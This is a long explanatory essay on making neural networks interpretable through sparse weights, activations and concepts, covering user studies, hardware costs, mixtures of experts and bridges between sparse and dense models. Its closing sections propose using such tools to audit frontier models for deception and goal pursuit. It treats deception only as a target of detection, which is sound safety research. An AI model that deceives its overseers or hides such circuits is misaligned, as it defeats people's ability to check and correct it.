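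In about 1,000 tasks per layer, workers were right 63.0 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 percent with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.3 percent. The result held whether or not the correct photo belonged to the class, so workers were predicting the model's behaviour and not just recognising an object.

Five units are roughly a fifth of those a sparse class score uses, but only about one in 400 of the 2,048 a dense score uses. The experiment therefore shows that a short sample represents a sparse layer much better than a dense one. It doesn't show how well people would do if they studied the whole dense layer, though hardly anyone would read that many units to understand one class.

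The evidence on explaining errors is weaker because the experiment had no dense layer for comparison. Workers could usually find the pattern of the unit that had caused a mistake. In 60 percent of cases, they judged it a better match for the photo than the top unit for the correct class, compared with 11 percent for a random unit.

Another task did compare the two layers. Workers looked at photos that strongly activated a unit and described what the photos had in common. They found a shared pattern in 20 percent more cases for the sparse layer. Both layers take input from the same units, so fitting the sparse layer seems to have selected the ones people find clearer.

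### Explanations as help with a decision

People often need to decide whether to accept a model's answer, rather than predict what it will be. Bogani, Debole and colleagues studied this in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), with 705 people and two classifiers that each used six named concepts. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the other distinguished between two species of sparrow. The classifier was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

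On the emails, people without help were right 76 percent of the time. Seeing the classifier's answer raised this to 81 percent. Showing the concepts as well gave 83 percent, as did letting people change the concepts and see the new answer, but neither was significantly better than the answer alone. The concepts helped more on emails that the classifier got wrong, where people who saw them were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the answer.

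This is the opposite of the apartment result, where visible weights made mistakes harder to correct. One possible reason is that readers can check a concept such as "time pressure" against the email, and a wrong concept gives them reason to doubt the answer. Every number on the apartment screen was correct, and the model erred because it left out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

In the two studies, the concepts helped people more than the classifier's answer alone, but only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively changed them. Bogani and colleagues used six concepts throughout to keep the task manageable, so the experiments can't show whether six concepts work better than sixty.

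Language models are harder to test in this way because interpreting their units takes training and time, about a day per circuit even for OpenAI's researchers. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a tool for exploring the units of sparse autoencoders. Twelve computer science students tried the tool, all of whom had already taken part in research on language models. The study was designed to evaluate the tool's components and ease of use, not whether sparse units are easier to understand than dense ones.

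### Longer explanations can be more convincing

People also have to believe short explanations. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) question the assumption that people find shorter rules more plausible in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They showed crowd workers pairs of rules and asked which rule seemed more plausible. The two rules were about equally reliable, but one was usually longer.

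The table shows how strongly people's preferences depended on rule length, from −1 (always preferring the shorter rule) to 1 (always preferring the longer one). The right-hand column shows results from a repeat of the study with people who had passed a test on the meaning of "and".

| Subject of the rules | All workers | Workers tested on "and" |
|---|---|---|
| poisonous mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
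| quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| traffic accidents | 0.05 | – |
| films | −0.01 | – |

People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities and had no significant preference for the other subjects. Some workers had probably read "and" as in "friends and colleagues", where each added group makes the total larger, although each condition added to a rule leaves fewer cases. Testing workers for this misreading removed the preference for cities but not for mushrooms.

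Two rules learned from the mushroom data show why a longer rule can be more appealing. The short rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul. The long rule does so if it has a white veil, close gills, no bruising, a single ring and a silky stalk. The short rule covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and the long one covers 2,192, and neither covers any edible ones, but the long rule reads more like a description of a poisonous mushroom.

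Fürnkranz and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results on whether people understand smaller models better. In one, larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident. In another, students called larger models more comprehensible when they knew the subject and less comprehensible when they didn't. In a third, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

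These findings are a good reason not to judge explanations by how convincing they seem, but they don't give much reason to make explanations longer. If a network recognises poisonous mushrooms only by smell, an explanation that also mentions gills and veils would be more convincing but false. It is better to list other typical properties separately, as "supporting factors" that the rule doesn't use. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts found rules more plausible with such a list.

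### A few wrong concepts

A short explanation doesn't help if its few concepts are vague or wrong. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) distinguishes the number of units in an explanation from their form, since a typical example may contain far more information than a single property, even though each counts as one unit.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measured how often sparse concept classifiers use concepts that are actually present. They used bird photos that people had labelled with 312 attributes, such as wing colour. These are three of their models, with the number of active concepts worked out from the reported sparsity:

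| How the model gets its concepts | Active concepts per photo | Share that are correct | Accuracy on species |
|---|---|---|---|
| from CLIP, with an L1 penalty | 8 | 18% | 68.8% |
| from CLIP, with an L0 penalty | 51 | 15% | 83.2% |
| from human labels, with random on-off gates | 11 | 54% | 77.5% |

The most accurate model gets its concepts wrong most often. The model with the shortest explanations gets about four in five of its concepts wrong, so a reader would learn more from the 11 concepts in the bottom row.

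To see whether people notice, the researchers showed 50 participants the active concepts for 30 photos each and asked whether the model had probably classified the photo correctly. They defined trust as the average rating. Trust correlated strongly with the share of correct concepts (0.94). Its correlations with sparsity (0.63) and accuracy (−0.47) were not statistically significant. Judging by the p-values, the correlations appear to be based on only about eight models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

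The usual reply is that sparsity was never meant to be enough by itself. Panousis and Marcos propose a single score that is high only if a model is sparse, accurate and right about its concepts. This is sensible where concept labels exist, but most datasets don't list the true concepts in each image. Using more concepts isn't a complete solution either, because when participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study had 32 concepts to check, they missed over 40 percent of the ones present.

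### Trusting a simple model too much

People may trust a model too much when it is easy to understand. In the first apartment experiment, people were more confident in the model with two visible weights than in the one with eight hidden weights, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The difference didn't recur in the second experiment, and it didn't lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments. The stronger evidence of over-trust is that visible weights made people accept the inflated price.

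However, over-trust isn't specific to sparse models, because long explanations can cause it too. Lage and colleagues cite a study of medical decision aids by Bussone and colleagues, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust and made people rely on the system too much. Giving short explanations or none prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust.

The trust that Panousis and Marcos measured has a related weakness. A high average rating shows that people believed the model, but they may not have been able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. People could trust a classifier because its concepts are accurate, even if its weights are bad.

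One simple remedy is to have people make their own estimate before seeing the model's, as in the third apartment experiment. Another is to hide the weights until someone asks for them, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest but didn't test. Concepts that a reader can check against the input may also help, as they did with the fraudulent emails.

### Can machines do the reading?

People can take in an explanation of a few dozen parts at most. When people had 32 concepts to check, they spent about 1.4 seconds on each. At that pace, checking all 2,048 units of a dense last layer would take 49 minutes per photo. A language model could do it far faster, so it might seem that explanations no longer have to be short.

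Automated readers already do work that would take people far too long, such as writing the rules for single weights in sparse language models. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of people to test whether explanations help a reader predict a classifier's outputs. In one experiment, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, the number of concepts extracted from the classifier ranged from 3 to 500, and the best number was often very high. But the reader saw only the most important concepts, so the result shows that extracting many concepts is compatible with a short explanation, not that a machine can make good use of a long one.

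Sparsity can help even when a program, rather than a person, interprets the model. Wong and colleagues had a program turn positive sentences into negative ones by swapping one word, using lists of the words that raise or lower a unit's activation. The swaps changed the prediction 73 percent of the time with a sparse last layer and 52 percent with a dense one. The rules for single weights also worked better in sparse models, but they had to be short. A machine that could write and use long descriptions might reduce the advantage of sparse models.

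Machine readers also don't always judge explanations as people do. In a study for *CBM-Bench* (2026), 45 people rated whether concepts mixed several meanings, and they agreed with one another fairly well. Two computed scores meant to measure this mixing correlated with their ratings at only 0.51 and 0.18. The judgments also depend on which machine is used, as they did for the rules for single weights.

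If a person has to act on the result, the machine must also summarize what it has read, and the summary may leave out the important part. Tests on new inputs can catch some of these omissions.

Machines may be more useful for directing a person's attention than for replacing it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to recognise unusual cases and warn the user. In their last experiment, they wrote such a warning by hand, and it stopped the visible weights from doing harm.

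## What does sparsity cost, and how far does it scale?

Making only the last layer of a classifier sparse usually lowers accuracy by a percentage point or two. Setting nearly every weight of a language model to zero makes the model much worse at predicting text and greatly increases the computation it needs.

Gao and colleagues compared their weight-sparse language models on loss on Python code and the average number of edges per circuit, where lower is better for both. Among models with the same total number of weights, zeros included, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but higher loss. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, wider ones had both smaller circuits and lower loss.

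The benefit of width may seem odd, because extra zeros add nothing to any sum. What they add is choice, since training decides where the nonzero weights go as well as how large they are. Ten nonzero weights can fill 100 places in about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways, and 1,000 places in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways. Picking out one arrangement takes 44 bits in the smaller case and 78 in the larger. In general, the number of bits grows roughly as

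L0 × log N,

where L0 is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total. A wider model can also do anything a narrower one can, by leaving its extra units unconnected. And because more units share the same number of connections, each unit has fewer to read.

This benefit grows only logarithmically with N, since doubling N adds about one bit per nonzero weight. Training for longer doesn't avoid the trade-off either. Gao and colleagues found that it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

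### The limit at tens of millions of weights

Gao and colleagues report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Sheng and Fu worked at a similar scale in 2026. Their main models have about 416 million weights, and in the sparsest, a tenth of these (about 42 million) are nonzero.

One reason sparse networks are hard to scale may be that widening them adds zeros much faster than nonzero weights. Suppose a matrix connects 2,000 units to 2,000 others, with 10 connections per unit. It has 20,000 nonzero weights among 4 million entries. Getting ten times as many nonzero weights without giving any unit more connections requires layers ten times as wide, which gives the matrix 400 million entries. If the hardware processes zeros like any other number, this takes a hundred times as much computation. Adding layers instead of width would avoid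 this problem.

### Where the computation goes

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors have circuits, called Tensor Cores, that multiply whole blocks of neighbouring numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form useful blocks, so a program that skips the zeros normally has to use the slower part. It must skip about 94 percent of the operations to match the speed of the Tensor Cores, before counting the time it takes to find the nonzero weights. In practice, Gao and colleagues found the slower part more efficient when less than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero.

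Nvidia's chips can also skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, with at least two zeros in every group of four weights. This can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually gained less. They argue that no chip could close the gap completely, because a chip built for dense networks moves blocks of numbers along fixed routes, while one built for sparse networks needs extra space for wiring that can send any weight anywhere.

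Training adds other dense steps. Choosing which weights to keep requires computing an update for every weight, including those currently at zero. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight. The weights become sparse only gradually, a process that takes 80 percent of the training run for the largest and sparsest models.

Some of this work goes into units that the model stops using. If a unit's output is always zero, it has no effect on the loss, so training gets no signal for making it useful again. Gao and colleagues report many such dead units. They keep at least four weights per unit, which is meant to prevent this, but doing so raises the loss, and they are unsure whether to use the minimum again. Networks with sparse activations also have dead units. Korznikov and colleagues reset rarely active neurons every 1,000 training steps, yet 22.9 percent of neurons were dead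 in their widest and sparsest model.

### Faster software for sparse weights

Since then, *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu, 2026) has introduced a layer that stores and multiplies only the nonzero weights. It stores three numbers for each of these weights (its value, row and column), so it needs less storage than a dense matrix only when more than two thirds of the weights are zero. On a single large layer with 99 percent zeros, processing four inputs at a time, a training step took 64 microseconds, compared with 497 for a dense layer, so removing 99 percent of the weights made the step only about 8 times as fast.

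The gain disappeared when they trained a small GPT-2 with sparse feedforward layers:

| Zeros in the feedforward layers | Perplexity | Peak memory | Training time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (dense model) | 29.7 | 2,032 MB | 40 ms |
| 50% | 36.9 | 2,127 MB | 453 ms |
| 90% | 77.3 | 1,498 MB | 127 ms |
| 99% | 130.3 | 1,366 MB | 71 ms |

At 99 percent sparsity, training used a third less memory than the dense model but took 1.8 times as long, and perplexity more than quadrupled. These models all have the same width, so they show the tradeoff at its worst. Badour and colleagues also save a lot of computation by calculating gradients only for existing connections, which isn't possible with the rule Gao and colleagues use.

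These results don't replace the estimate of 100 to 1,000, because they don't compare sparse and dense models of equal ability. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) does make that comparison, and it found that with limited training data, sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones using 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. But the paper's figure counts operations rather than running time, and its sparsity level, chosen to make the best use of computation, may be far too low to give small circuits.

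### Sparse activations are cheaper

Activation sparsity fits existing hardware better. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) added a mild L1 penalty on the neurons of models with up to 2 billion parameters and wrote software to skip the inactive ones. The largest model ran 20.5 percent faster and trained 21.9 percent faster than its dense version. It averaged 48.8 percent on seven tests, compared with 49.1 percent for the dense version. The speedup is modest because attention stays dense and the software must still compute one full set of sums to find which neurons are active.

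In Cetin and colleagues' experiments, an average of only 24 neurons per feedforward layer were active for each token. A person could examine that many, whereas many models built for speed keep hundreds active. But the researchers were aiming for efficiency, and their results don't show whether each neuron has one meaning.

Korznikov and colleagues compared small sparse and dense models trained on children's stories. In a model with eight active neurons per layer, automatic descriptions of the neurons distinguished passages that activated a neuron from those that didn't 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent in a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would score 50 percent. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one to reach that loss.

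They also trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities, and fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where K is the number of active neurons and M is the width of the feedforward layers relative to the representation they read. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for much larger models.

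### Experts that write to separate places

Gao and colleagues suggest combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts. Since each token uses only some experts, the model could have more nonzero weights in total without using them all at once, which might make superposition less necessary.

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Mixture of Wide Experts*. In an ordinary mixture of experts, every selected expert can write to every channel of the representation, so their outputs overlap. In the new design, each feedforward layer has 768 tiny experts and 768 channels, and each expert writes only to its own channel. The router selects 38 experts per token. Each expert has eight hidden units with one outgoing weight each, so at most one in 768 weights in the output matrix is nonzero. That matrix is almost as sparse as OpenAI's sparsest models, but the input weights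 remain dense.

The researchers compared three 19-layer models that use nearly the same computation per token. A language model described what activates each output channel, and the score measures how much better the description fits that channel than others do:

| Model | Loss | Readability score | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | 2.45 | 0.375 | 104 million |
| ordinary mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 | 364 million |
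| experts with separate outputs | 2.42 | 0.523 | 274 million |

The new design beat the dense model on both loss and readability. It also scored slightly higher than the 0.489 reached by a sparse autoencoder fitted to the dense model. But it lost nearly all the improvement in loss that an ordinary mixture of experts achieves over the dense model. A company that already uses a mixture of experts would therefore have to accept worse predictions to gain readability. The channels are also separated only within one layer's output, since attention and later layers can mix them again.

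*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) is more optimistic about ordinary experts. It suggests that routing each token to an ever smaller share of the experts could make models readable with no loss of performance, though it doesn't claim that each expert has only one meaning. The ordinary mixture's low score in the table doesn't refute this, because it is for the combined output, not the individual experts.

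### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Because dense models are so much cheaper, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They start with a finished dense model and train a sparse model beside it, joined by *bridges*. There is one bridge before every attention layer and every feedforward layer. Each has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates back. Training combines four goals:

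1. **Predict text.** The sparse model learns to predict the next token, as usual.
2. **Translate accurately.** At each bridge, the encoder's output should match the sparse model's activations, and the decoder's output should match the dense model's.
3. **Switch from dense to sparse.** The dense model processes the text up to some bridge, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the job. The final probabilities should match those of the dense model alone.
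4. **Switch from sparse to dense.** The sparse model starts and the dense model finishes, with the same target.

The mixed passes matter because two models can have activations that are easy to translate into each other but use them differently. If switching to the sparse model at any layer still gives the dense model's answer, the two models' computations must correspond at least roughly. The test is incomplete because each mixed pass switches models only once. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four feedforward layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model runs each one, and most of them switch more than once.

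#### Two steering tests

If the bridges work, changing one meaningful channel in the sparse model should translate into a useful change in the dense model. Suppose a channel in the sparse model is +1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, so changing double to single means adding −2. If the decoder turns an increase of 1 in this channel into (0.3, −0.1, 0.5) in the dense model, the translated change is (−0.6, 0.2, −1.0). The researchers can apply all or part of this change. They also rescale it, because the two models' activations differ in size.

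Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. They gave it code with a double-quoted string and added the change that represents a single quotation mark. The probability that the model would close the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

The other test used the colon that should follow `while True` but not `return True`, which should end the line. One channel in a second sparse model was strongly negative throughout lines that start with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which need a colon. When the researchers gave the dense model `return True` and added the change towards `while True`, the probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than that of the single quotation mark had.

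These tests show that a unit found in a sparse model can point to a direction that the dense model uses, and that the direction has roughly the predicted effect, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The researchers chose both units by hand, in small models and for simple tasks. A simpler method might work as well, such as subtracting the dense model's average activations on single-quoted strings from those on double-quoted strings and steering with the difference.

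Like sparse autoencoders, bridges leave some error, and whatever the dense model does with the untranslated part stays unexplained. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that sparse and dense models are alike, since the same tokens are hard to predict for both, about as consistently as for two dense models. This is weak evidence of shared circuits, because some tokens would be hard for any model.

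### Other ways to start from a dense model

Draye and colleagues further trained already trained models to make their attention sparse, then compared the circuits before and after. The overlap was limited, though above chance. The researchers consider this a success because they want to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways, but it makes the sparse version an unreliable guide to the original model.

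Another approach keeps the dense model and looks for connections that can be ignored. Superposition can leave unrelated factors connected by accident. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a single-layer transformer and calls such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. If researchers could identify these weights reliably, they might be able to remove them and recover a sparse model of the circuits that matter. The LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a more direct method, which fits transcoders whose units are either connected or not, with no weak links to ignore. Its developer calls the current version's memory use "terrible".

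Some researchers doubt that dense models need so much untangling. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the feedforward neurons of ordinary language models give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why a well-known image classifier had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

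Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis in an informal essay. If it is right, readable neurons would be a poor reason to use 100 times as much compute for a weight-sparse model. Reducing the number of connections could still be a good reason, because a neuron with a clear meaning in a dense model may have thousands of them.

### Proposals for large models

Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train the most capable models with sparse weights. Gao wrote in a forum post that the main goal is a fully interpreted model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If the present ratio held, training such a model would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training GPT-3.

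Researchers would study such a model much as biologists study fruit flies to learn about other animals. They would catalogue recurring patterns in its circuits, such as looking up an earlier token and copying its type, and then search for the same patterns in larger dense models. This depends on different models learning similar circuits. The bracket-counting model offers some support, because dense models also failed on long lists, but one shared error is limited evidence that a whole catalogue would apply to other models.

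The other proposal saves computation by explaining only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, refusing requests or pursuing goals. Researchers would train a sparse model with bridges to a frontier model, using only text that concerns that behaviour. Gao and colleagues think this could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Choosing the text would be difficult, because a sparse model trained on known examples of deception might match the frontier model on those and miss a form that nobody had included.

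OpenAI also hopes for cheaper ways to train interpretable models, and says that its results don't guarantee success with more capable systems.

### What if there is no short description?

Commenting on the forum post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits. He said that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that even in the best case, complex behaviour in capable models would produce extremely large circuits, which people might be able to read only with automated tools. They also raise the worse possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

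Sparsity can't remove this obstacle, because it shortens a description only if a shorter one exists. In a model with 10 million nonzero weights among a billion, recording which weights are nonzero can take about 81 million bits, or 10 megabytes. That is roughly the text of twenty novels, and it doesn't include the value of any weight or the meaning of any unit.

A list of weights can still be much longer than the best explanation. A multiplication table may fill pages, but the rule that produces it fits on one line. If a sparse model's circuits reuse a few patterns, a reader could learn those patterns instead of every connection. Closing strings and counting brackets follow short rules, which is partly why they made good test cases. Millions of unrelated facts have no short rule, so a full explanation of a model that knows them will be long whatever its architecture.

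Deception might depend on a small circuit that determines whether the model tells the truth, with a large store of knowledge supplying the details. A sparse model could then help people find the circuit without explaining everything it draws on. But if the decision depends on thousands of small considerations about the listener and the situation, even a faithful circuit would be too large to understand.
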